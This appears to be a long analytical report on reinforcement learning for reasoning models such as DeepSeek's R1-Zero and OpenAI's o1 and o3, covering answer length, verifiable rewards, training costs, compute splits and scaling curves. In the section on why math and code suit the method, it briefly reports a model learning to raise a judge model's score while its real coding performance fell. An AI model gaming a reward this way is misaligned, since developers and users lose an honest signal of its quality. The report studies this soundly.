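R1-Zero's reward gave no credit for length, yet its solutions grew steadily longer during training. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, and only the two in which it checks its work reach the right answer. Both have an advantage of 1.73, which applies to every token, including the passages where the model checks itself. Training makes those passages more likely, so the model checks more often and writes more. Backtracking and trying a second approach can become more common in the same way, as long as they lead to more correct answers.

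The record of R1-Zero's training is consistent with this account. DeepSeek counted the uses of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, since longer text would contain more of these words even if the reasoning hadn't improved.

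At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum solution length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the average length and the AIME score jumped. The old limit had apparently been cutting off some attempts that would have succeeded. Part of the model's gain from reinforcement learning therefore depended on using more inference compute.

The algorithm may also lead to longer answers. The 2024 version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000. This could make wrong answers longer without improving the model. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* leaves out the division, so it is unclear whether R1-Zero's training had this bias.

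Training also taught R1 to write more on harder problems. It uses fewer than 100 tokens on a question like 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 on the easier problems from math competitions, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 still sometimes overthinks simple questions.

### Why math and code suit the method

The method needs millions of checks on whether an answer is correct, and these checks must be inexpensive and hard to game. Many math problems have a single correct answer, which a program can compare with the model's. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included 26,000 such problems, along with coding problems, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

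A computer can check code by running it against tests, but someone has to prepare the tests, and contest websites often keep theirs private. DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases for thousands of contest problems. DeepSeek then threw out tests that known correct submissions failed and kept tests that exposed mistakes in incorrect submissions.

For tasks such as creative writing, no simple rule can determine whether an answer is good. A lab can train another model to act as judge, but the model in training may learn to score higher with the judge without giving better answers. When DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. In R1's final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used such rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

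Slow checks also limit reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did relatively little of it on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in existing software, V3 scored 42.0% and R1 scored 49.2%. On Codeforces, where DeepSeek had trained much more heavily, the rating rose from 1,134 for V3 (better than 59% of human competitors) to 2,029 for R1 (better than 96%). Both models came from the same base, so the contrast is some evidence that gains were larger where the lab trained more, though contest problems may also be easier to improve on.

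The benefits extend beyond math and code. Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models across its collection of benchmarks. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about a tenth of the tests, but they scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. They had little advantage at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. But several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a large ordinary model with a reputation for good writing, on a test of creative, open-ended answers. Large gains are more likely on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but ease of checking doesn't fully predict where they appear.

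### OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, with results for an earlier version, o1-preview. The table compares both with GPT-4o. The percentages are for a single attempt at each problem. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and a higher Codeforces rating means better performance against human programmers.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
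| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, slightly higher than in the detailed results. Unless it stated otherwise, OpenAI ran o1 at the highest inference-compute setting, so the scores reflect the model's performance with extensive reasoning. In the simulated Codeforces contests, the models could submit up to ten solutions per problem.

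OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Like the human contestants, the model had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 answers to each. It scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. OpenAI's system generated many candidate programs for each problem and selected 50 to submit. Selecting them at random would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal.

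Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much smaller. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 38.8% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 48.9% for the December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek took the o1 figure from official reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two models may not have been tested in the same way. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model from October 2024, scored 50.8%, slightly more than either o1 or R1. At the end of 2024, reasoning training had greatly improved performance on contest problems but had not yet given these models a lead at fixing real software.

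OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1. According to Epoch AI, o3 did better than o1 on standard math, science and coding tests, and much better on a set of longer software tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI said it had used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which Epoch AI takes to mean compute for the reasoning stage alone. At the launch, OpenAI showed a chart in which AIME scores rose fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in training compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute.

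The chart is the most direct public evidence that putting more compute into this line of research raised OpenAI's scores. It doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI may also have improved its training data and algorithms between the two models. Epoch AI acknowledges that these improvements could account for most of the progress.

These results date from 2024 and 2025 and are now of little use for judging the best models. o1 had already reached 93% on AIME in OpenAI's most expensive setup, which left little room for later models to score higher, and OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

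### Other differences between the models

Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference in scores between GPT-4o and o1 came from reinforcement learning, because they don't know whether the two models share a base model. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1 and thinks o3 may have started from the newer GPT-4.1. A better base model could raise scores even if the reasoning training stayed the same. The R1-Zero experiment avoids this problem.

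Reasoning models also write far more. DeepSeek tested R1 and GPT-4o on 366 problems from math competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote 711 tokens. When DeepSeek let GPT-4o attempt each problem 16 times and took the most common answer, GPT-4o used more tokens than R1, but its score barely improved. Extra tokens evidently help a model that makes separate attempts less than they help one that can build on and correct its earlier work. The comparison doesn't show how well R1 would do if it had to answer in 711 tokens, so it can't separate what R1 learned from the benefit of writing more.

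The choice of tests also favors reasoning models. Developers choose which results to announce, and even independent benchmarks tend to use self-contained problems with answers that are easy to check, the kind that suits reinforcement learning best. In OpenAI's own comparison, human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for math, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks that mainly involved language.

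Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute also depends on the test. The institute measured how benchmark scores had risen with pretraining compute in earlier models from the same developer, then calculated how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. For Anthropic's models, the estimates ranged from no gain to a 100-fold gain, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock version of AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

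## What the first scale-ups cost and why early spending returned so much

The best-known cost estimate for reasoning training is Epoch AI's January 2025 figure of $1 million for DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI calculated it before DeepSeek had disclosed how many solutions the model generated during training. DeepSeek has since published its own figure, which is less than a third as large. Hardly any other developer has published such a figure.

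### How large the first reasoning stages were

Epoch AI based its estimate on a count of tokens. It read two figures off the charts in DeepSeek's paper, about 8,000 training steps and an average solution length of 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the number of solutions per step at the time, so Epoch AI used the figure from DeepSeek's earlier math research, which had 1,024 questions per step with 64 solutions each. That makes about 2 trillion tokens. Generating a token and training on it takes roughly 8 FLOP for each of the 37 billion parameters the model uses at a time, which gives 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or about 20% of V3's pretraining compute. If the chips worked as efficiently as they had in pretraining, this would have cost about $1 million, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining V3. Epoch AI said its biggest uncertainty was the number of solutions per step.

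That number was far too high. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero generated about 5 million solutions in all, while Epoch AI had assumed more than 500 million. Putting the disclosed numbers into the same formula gives roughly 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, about 0.2% of pretraining compute. If the solutions were twice as long as Epoch AI assumed, the share would be about half a percent.

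The cost did not fall nearly as much. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips, a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for about 198 hours. That is 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Training the finished R1 took another 41,000 chip-hours and preparing examples for it took 5,000, bringing the total to $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that this figure first appeared in the supplement to the *Nature* article and does not include the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

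The disclosed hours and number of solutions imply that the chips ran at about 1% of their peak speed, compared with 23% during pretraining. Waiting is a likely reason, since many chips may have had little to do while the longest solutions finished. R1-Zero wrote its solutions in about 650 rounds, averaging 18 minutes each. A solution of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes at 50 tokens a second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers. Epoch AI had overestimated both the number of tokens and the efficiency of the chips, and these errors partly cancelled out in its cost estimate.

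R1-Zero's reinforcement learning can therefore count as 20%, 4% or 0.2% of pretraining, depending on whether one uses Epoch AI's estimate, chip-hours or FLOP recalculated from the disclosed numbers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts it at 3.75% of pretraining compute, evidently by comparing chip-hours. Chip-hours are the best measure of what the gains cost, because a lab pays for idle chips too.

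Two other developers have disclosed enough for an estimate. Nvidia reports using 140,000 H100-hours for the reinforcement learning of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, almost the same as R1's total. Assuming the chips ran at 30% of peak speed, Epoch AI estimates that this came to about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain the Meta model it was built on. At R1-Zero's efficiency, the same chip-hours would have produced less than a tenth as many FLOP. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, had only 90 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 64 problems and 8 solutions per problem. At around 10,000 tokens per solution, that comes to about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which a single H100 at 30% of peak speed could perform in a day and a half.

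| Reasoning stage | Chip-hours | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, Epoch AI's 2025 estimate | not given | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 20% of FLOP |
| R1-Zero, from DeepSeek's disclosures | 101,000 | about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 4% of chip-hours, 0.2% of FLOP |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 | about 10<sup>23</sup> | under 1% of FLOP |
| Phi-4-reasoning | not given | about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | under 0.01% of FLOP |
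| o1 and o3 | undisclosed | o3 ten times o1 | undisclosed |

Before reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained its model on reasoning text written by R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on text from OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI had no such help when it built o1. Nvidia's and Microsoft's low costs show how cheaply a company can build a reasoning model once another company has made one, but they are little guide to what the first one cost.

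The only public number for OpenAI is the tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably a larger model than R1, which would have made each solution take more compute, but it cannot tell how many solutions OpenAI used. It concludes that the reasoning stages of o1 and most likely o3 were smaller than the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

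### What the price of a final run leaves out

DeepSeek's $294,000 figure covers the runs that produced R1-Zero and R1. The company first tested the method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and the results gave it the confidence to scale up. It doesn't give the cost of those tests or of its failed attempts at step-by-step grading and tree search. Epoch AI's estimate also left out experiments, salaries and overheads.

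Epoch AI suspects that such costs could be large for reasoning models, because a lab may have to run many experiments in parallel to learn which problems and rewards work. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, offer a rare public example. Their study compared variants of a method that already worked, yet it used more than 400,000 chip-hours. The longest run took 100,000 of those, so the other runs together used at least three times as many.

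Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs for OpenAI's models in general use a tenth of the related research compute. If the same ratio held for R1's reasoning, the whole effort would have cost about $3 million in compute. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it did, but even $3 million is small for a rich lab, so the cost of chips alone was hardly the obstacle.

The $0.1 million and $1 million in Amodei's essay are the costs of scaling up a method that already works. A lab setting its budget in 2022 faced the cost of finding the method, including the years of staff time and the failures that the o1 team describes. This matters for the claim that labs underfunded the work, because we can't infer the return on the first million dollars in 2022 from a high return on the last million in 2024.

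### Ten times more from a small base

Once a lab has a working method, increasing a small budget tenfold barely changes the total. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, works this out for the cost of training a model. If pretraining costs 1 and reinforcement learning costs r, multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten multiplies the whole training bill by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

If a lab spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining (r = 1%), a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning spending raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining cost, an increase of about 9%. If the lab already spends the same amount on each, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining cost, which is 5.5 times as much.

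| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Training bill after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 times |
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 4% (R1-Zero, in chip-hours) | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord suggests that the step from o1 to o3 may have resembled the 1% row, though OpenAI has not published the shares. He also estimates that by October 2025 labs had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. If reinforcement learning already made up half of those costs, another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000.

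The early steps look even better when compared with spending more on inference. Ord reads OpenAI's results as showing that ten times more reinforcement learning improved a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. Tripling the tokens triples the cost of every answer for as long as customers use the model, so a lab that serves millions of people would much rather pay a one-time increase of 9% in training costs.

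Early scale-ups of reinforcement learning could be worthwhile even if the method wasn't a particularly efficient way to use compute. A mediocre return on each tenfold increase is still a bargain when the increase costs almost nothing. The same bargain would have been available earlier if the method had worked then, since reinforcement learning's share of compute was even smaller.

### An illustrative model of a divided budget

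The same reasoning can be extended to a lab that has a fixed budget and must take money from pretraining to pay for reinforcement learning. The weights in the following model are invented. Suppose that

performance = 2 ln(pretraining) + ln(reinforcement learning)

and that the two budgets add up to 100. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount whenever spending multiplies by the same factor. The 2 means that doubling pretraining helps twice as much as doubling reinforcement learning, so the model favors the established line of research.

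A lab that spends 99 units on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning has a performance of 2 ln(99) + ln(1), or 9.19. If it moves 9 units to reinforcement learning, performance rises to 2 ln(90) + ln(10), or 11.30. Cutting pretraining by 9% lowers performance by 0.19, while spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises it by 2.30. Doubling the whole budget at the old split would add 3 ln(2), or 2.08, slightly less than the 2.11 the lab gained without spending more.

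The last column of the table gives the total budget that a lab would need to perform as well without changing its original split.

| Pretraining / reinforcement learning | Performance | Value of one more unit of reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Equivalent budget at 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 / 1 | 9.19 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 95 / 5 | 10.72 | 9.5 | 166 |
| 90 / 10 | 11.30 | 4.5 | 202 |
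| 80 / 20 | 11.76 | 2.0 | 235 |
| 67 / 33 | 11.91 | 1.0 | 247 |
| 50 / 50 | 11.74 | 0.5 | 234 |

One more unit of spending improves performance by about 2 divided by the pretraining budget if it goes to pretraining, or 1 divided by the reinforcement learning budget if it goes to reinforcement learning. The best split gives pretraining exactly twice as much as reinforcement learning, because the two gains are then equal. Moving to that split improves the model about as much as having 2.5 times the original budget would. Most of the gain comes from the first money moved, and moving money past the best split makes the model worse. At the best split, the lab can improve the model only by increasing its total spending.

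Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fourfold each year. At that rate, the whole gain from redirection in this example equals about eight months of ordinary growth in spending. Redirection can therefore be very profitable for a lab and still contribute less to its progress over several years than a growing budget does.

The result depends heavily on the starting point, however. The best split is worth 5.3 times the original budget if the lab begins with 0.1% of its budget in reinforcement learning, and 11 times if it begins with 0.01%. The model breaks down at zero, where the logarithm is minus infinity, although chatbots without any reasoning training worked. It therefore can't be used to estimate what the very first spending on the method was worth.

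It also assumes that the method already exists, that neither budget reaches a ceiling, and that each tenfold increase helps equally at any scale. It further assumes that reinforcement learning improves a poor base model as much as a good one, which is almost certainly false. Under these assumptions, the best share is always a third, however rich the lab becomes.

Some evidence suggests that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from pretraining and reinforcement learning compute. The researchers used it to simulate 260 total budgets from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for each model size, with 400 ways to split each budget, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total. A lab that kept the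 same split as its budget grew could therefore end up giving reinforcement learning too little. These results are simulated, and the largest budget is about 3,000 times smaller than V3's pretraining compute, so they give little guidance on the right share at a frontier lab.

### What OpenAI's curves imply about later increases

How much each further tenfold increase in compute improves performance is a separate question from how little the first ones cost. Ord estimates this mainly from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plot AIME scores against reinforcement learning compute and inference compute. The compute axes are logarithmic and each appears to span a factor of about 100, though OpenAI removed the numbers. Across that range, the score rises from about 33% to 66% with more training compute and from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute.

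Ord concludes that the training line is about half as steep as the inference line, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. If 100 times more inference compute raises a score from 20% to 80%, the same improvement through reinforcement learning takes 10,000 times more training compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this. The score on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

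The 10,000 is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,000 times more training, and at the slope in the o3 chart it would take about 7,000 times more. Small errors in reading a slope produce large errors in the multiple, but even 4,000 is far above 100.

To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord adds estimates that 100 times more pretraining helps about as much as 1,000 times more inference. Matching one generation of GPT would then take about a million times more reinforcement learning. He presents this as an educated guess, and the University of Oxford's archive lists the preprint as not peer reviewed. In the illustrative model, his numbers would raise the weight on pretraining from 2 to 3. The best split would then be 75 to 25, and moving to it from 99 to 1 would help as much as multiplying the budget by 1.8, instead of 2.5.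 Redirecting compute would still help substantially, but the gains that need little compute would run out sooner.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that, for problems a model can already solve by thinking longer, extra inference often seems to use compute more efficiently than extra reinforcement learning. But the institute doubts the figure of 10,000. The charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders cannot see. The o3 chart doesn't remove this doubt, because it comes from the same company and tests much the same skill.

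Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better algorithms and training problems can make the line steeper. It points to an improved recipe from Khatri and colleagues, which has more than twice the slope of standard GRPO on comparable tests. Doubling the slope in OpenAI's chart would close the gap Ord found by making training as productive as inference. The Khatri study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so its slope can't be applied directly to OpenAI's models. But it does show that a slope measured in 2024 isn't necessarily a permanent feature of the method.

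Labs also had little reason to economize at first. When reinforcement learning was only a small part of its training bill, OpenAI could waste some of that spending and still get a good return. DeepSeek seems to have been in the same position, since R1-Zero's chips ran at around 1% of their peak speed. If labs became more careful as budgets grew, Ord's curves understate what later spending could achieve.

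Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning has also made models capable of tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute, including many of METR's software tasks. Much of this gain comes from enabling models to use longer outputs well, so users still pay for more tokens, but that cost falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for that score, at roughly a third of the cost.

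Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how quickly the returns from reinforcement learning had to fall, but their dispute doesn't change the explanation of the early gains. Ord says reinforcement learning has been a good deal so far only because it started from so small a base, and Epoch AI also says the early returns were good enough without careful optimization.

### What ScaleRL found about ceilings and efficiency

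Khatri and colleagues studied those returns by training many models under controlled conditions, which OpenAI's charts don't allow. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and math problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems and measured the share of attempts the model got right as training continued. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)

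Here R is the success rate after C units of compute, R<sub>0</sub> is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches with unlimited compute. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose B is 1. With a tenth of C<sub>mid</sub>, the model makes 9% of its possible gain. With C<sub>mid</sub> it makes 50%, with ten times C<sub>mid</sub> 91%, and with a hundred times 99%. Each of the first two tenfold increases adds 41 percentage points, and the third adds only 8. Someone who saw only the middle of the curve could mistake it for a straight line.

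In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the model leveled off at about 65%. A power law, the formula usually used for pretraining, predicted an eventual 100% from the same data. The whole run took about as many chip-hours as R1-Zero, though on newer chips and with a far smaller model.

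Some choices in the training recipe raised the ceiling. Replacing a widely used loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, raised it by a large margin. The software that writes solutions and the software that learns from them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using higher precision in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer solutions, using more problems per step and starting from a larger model also raised it.

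Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. For example, having some chips keep generating new solutions while others updated the model reduced idle time. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation made little difference to either the ceiling or the speed. The researchers combined the best options into a recipe they call ScaleRL. Undoing any single choice in that recipe had little effect on the ceiling and mostly made training less efficient, so raising the ceiling and speeding up training are not as separate as the individual tests suggest.

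In these results, short solutions and small batches looked better at low compute and worse later on, so a manager who compared two teams after a brief trial could have funded the wrong one. The fitted curves partly solve this problem because they predicted long runs from shorter ones, but the fits became reliable only after the researchers discarded roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours.

More money would not have fixed a poor recipe, either. The study's first method, which was similar to GRPO, became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours, when too many solutions ran past the length limit. A lab with only that method could have spent ten times as much and gained little. Part of the value of a good recipe is that it lets a lab usefully spend more, which makes the better idea and the larger budget harder to separate as rival explanations.

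### Straight lines, ceilings and later scaling laws

Researchers in 2026 have tried to work out how labs should divide a reinforcement learning budget, as well as how large it should be. Khatri and colleagues had found that, for a moderate number of solutions per step, it hardly mattered whether they came from many problems or few. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends sampling more problems when the budget allows few steps, and more solutions per problem as the number of steps increases. It also finds that results depend on how the base model and the training problems match, so total compute alone doesn't predict them. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also considers the compute used to produce the reward. Checking only the final answer takes little compute but gives the model little information, while a trained grader can give more information about each step but uses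 compute that could have gone into more solutions.

The shape of the curve at higher budgets is still unsettled. In April 2026, Meta reported a straight line on a logarithmic scale for its Muse Spark model, which implies no ceiling within the range it tested. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared that kind of line with the S-shaped curve. The researchers trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 math problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. After 200 steps, the line and the curve both fitted the results almost perfectly and were often impossible to tell apart. The researchers then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

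Scores for the model trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while scores for the model trained on math and code began to level off, so the line increasingly overestimated them. Predictions were reliable for math and for the average across tests, but much less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the ambiguity. In a simplified mathematical model of how training shifts a language model between reasoning strategies, both formulas are close approximations over a limited range of compute.

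Their test doubled the compute. The increase from o1 to o3 was tenfold, and Amodei expected budgets to grow a hundredfold or more. A lab that saw a straight line in 2024 could reasonably expect the next increase to improve performance, particularly when it added so little to the cost of training, but it could not tell from the line how many further increases would do the same.

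## What the spending depended on

A first reasoning run could be cheap because the lab paying for it already had the other things the method needs. A lab that set aside $1 million in 2021 would have got little for it unless it also had a base model that could learn from the training, a recipe that worked, a willingness to pay for much longer answers, and problems whose answers a program could check.

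### A base model that sometimes succeeds

DeepSeek's researchers learned how much the base model matters when the first ones they tried were too weak. *DeepSeek-R1* describes early attempts on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, neither of which made meaningful progress on AIME. The models' answers grew longer but tended to be repetitive, and their reasoning became no more accurate. The researchers then moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters and saw large gains.

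Size explains only part of the difference, since reinforcement learning did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, which also has 7 billion parameters but had been specialized for math by Alibaba. A base model has to get some correct answers on its own, because under GRPO it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 10% of the time gets at least one correct answer on 81% of problems, while a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time does so on 1.6%. A lab training the weaker model would have to generate about 50 times as many solutions to find the same number of useful problems.

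If costs rose in proportion to the number of attempts needed per success, R1-Zero's $202,000 run would have cost about $10 million with the weaker model and about $10 billion with a model that succeeded once in a million attempts. The actual costs would be lower because success rates rise during training, but a rich lab could have afforded $10 million and not $10 billion. Whether the method was affordable in 2021 therefore depends on how often the models of the time succeeded. These experiments don't show when base models became good enough, because none of them used a base model from 2021 or 2022.

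Better base models may explain less of the gains after o1. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of gains came from later training on an unchanged base. But this is an outside assessment, and Epoch AI thinks o3 may have started from GPT-4.1.

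### Whether the training adds ability or draws it out

If a base model already solves a problem on rare occasions, reinforcement learning may only teach it to do so reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

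1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

The researchers compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, against versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. On six sets of math problems, the trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of math problems with pictures showed the same pattern.

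Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

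Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model mainly became more reliable on problems it had trained on, while the range of problems it could solve shrank.

Base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME questions from 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, so the researchers read the successful answers to the hardest questions. In five of six clear cases, the base model had produced at least one sound chain of thought. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

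Reasoning training would be worth paying for even if this is all it does, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't pick it out of 256 attempts. But the ability would then have come from pretraining, on which labs had already spent heavily, and a small further expense would have made it usable. That would help explain why so little money achieved so much, and why it would have achieved less with an earlier base model.

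### Replies to the pass@k result

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measure is biased against trained models. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind discussed here. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts. It would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts at that rate, so further training on it can't improve the model's pass@256. But the training makes the model's answers more alike, which can cause it to lose rare solutions to other problems.

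In the researchers' own training run, the model's average score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, while its score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, mostly early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers updated the model only on problems that it had failed eight times out of eight, its score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The model could learn from these failures because each wrong answer received a reward of −1, which made it less likely to repeat the same attempt.

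Some of this movement will be noise. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so a later success may look like a new ability. The experiments also used only models of about 7 billion parameters.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner demonstration. The researchers took puzzles from an old computer game about sorting robots and rewrote them in their own programming language, so that no model could have seen the solutions. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This also stalled, with almost no complete solutions, but it improved the model enough that they could switch back to rewarding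 only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate rose sharply, eventually reaching 100%.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something that its base model almost never does. In this case, the learning depended on a sequence of rewards that people designed for the purpose, and more compute for the ordinary method would probably have been wasted.

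Training for longer has had mixed results. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, an Nvidia method for extending the training, as evidence that a model can learn to solve letter puzzles on which its base model did poorly. But Nvidia's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains diminished after thousands of steps, and that the model then stopped improving or got worse.

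*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be right. A solution succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success falls exponentially with length. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes a 10-step solution 2.8% of the time and a 50-step solution about twice in 100 million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, those chances become 60% and 7.7%. The model can then solve problems that it could not solve in practice before, without having learned any new kind of step.

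Other studies from 2026 also disagree about how far the training can go:

- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that it changes a model's final outputs without reshaping how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.
- *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that solving more kinds of problems takes something extra, such as search, tools or a better model to learn from.
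- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) holds that a suitable curriculum of training problems can move the boundary.

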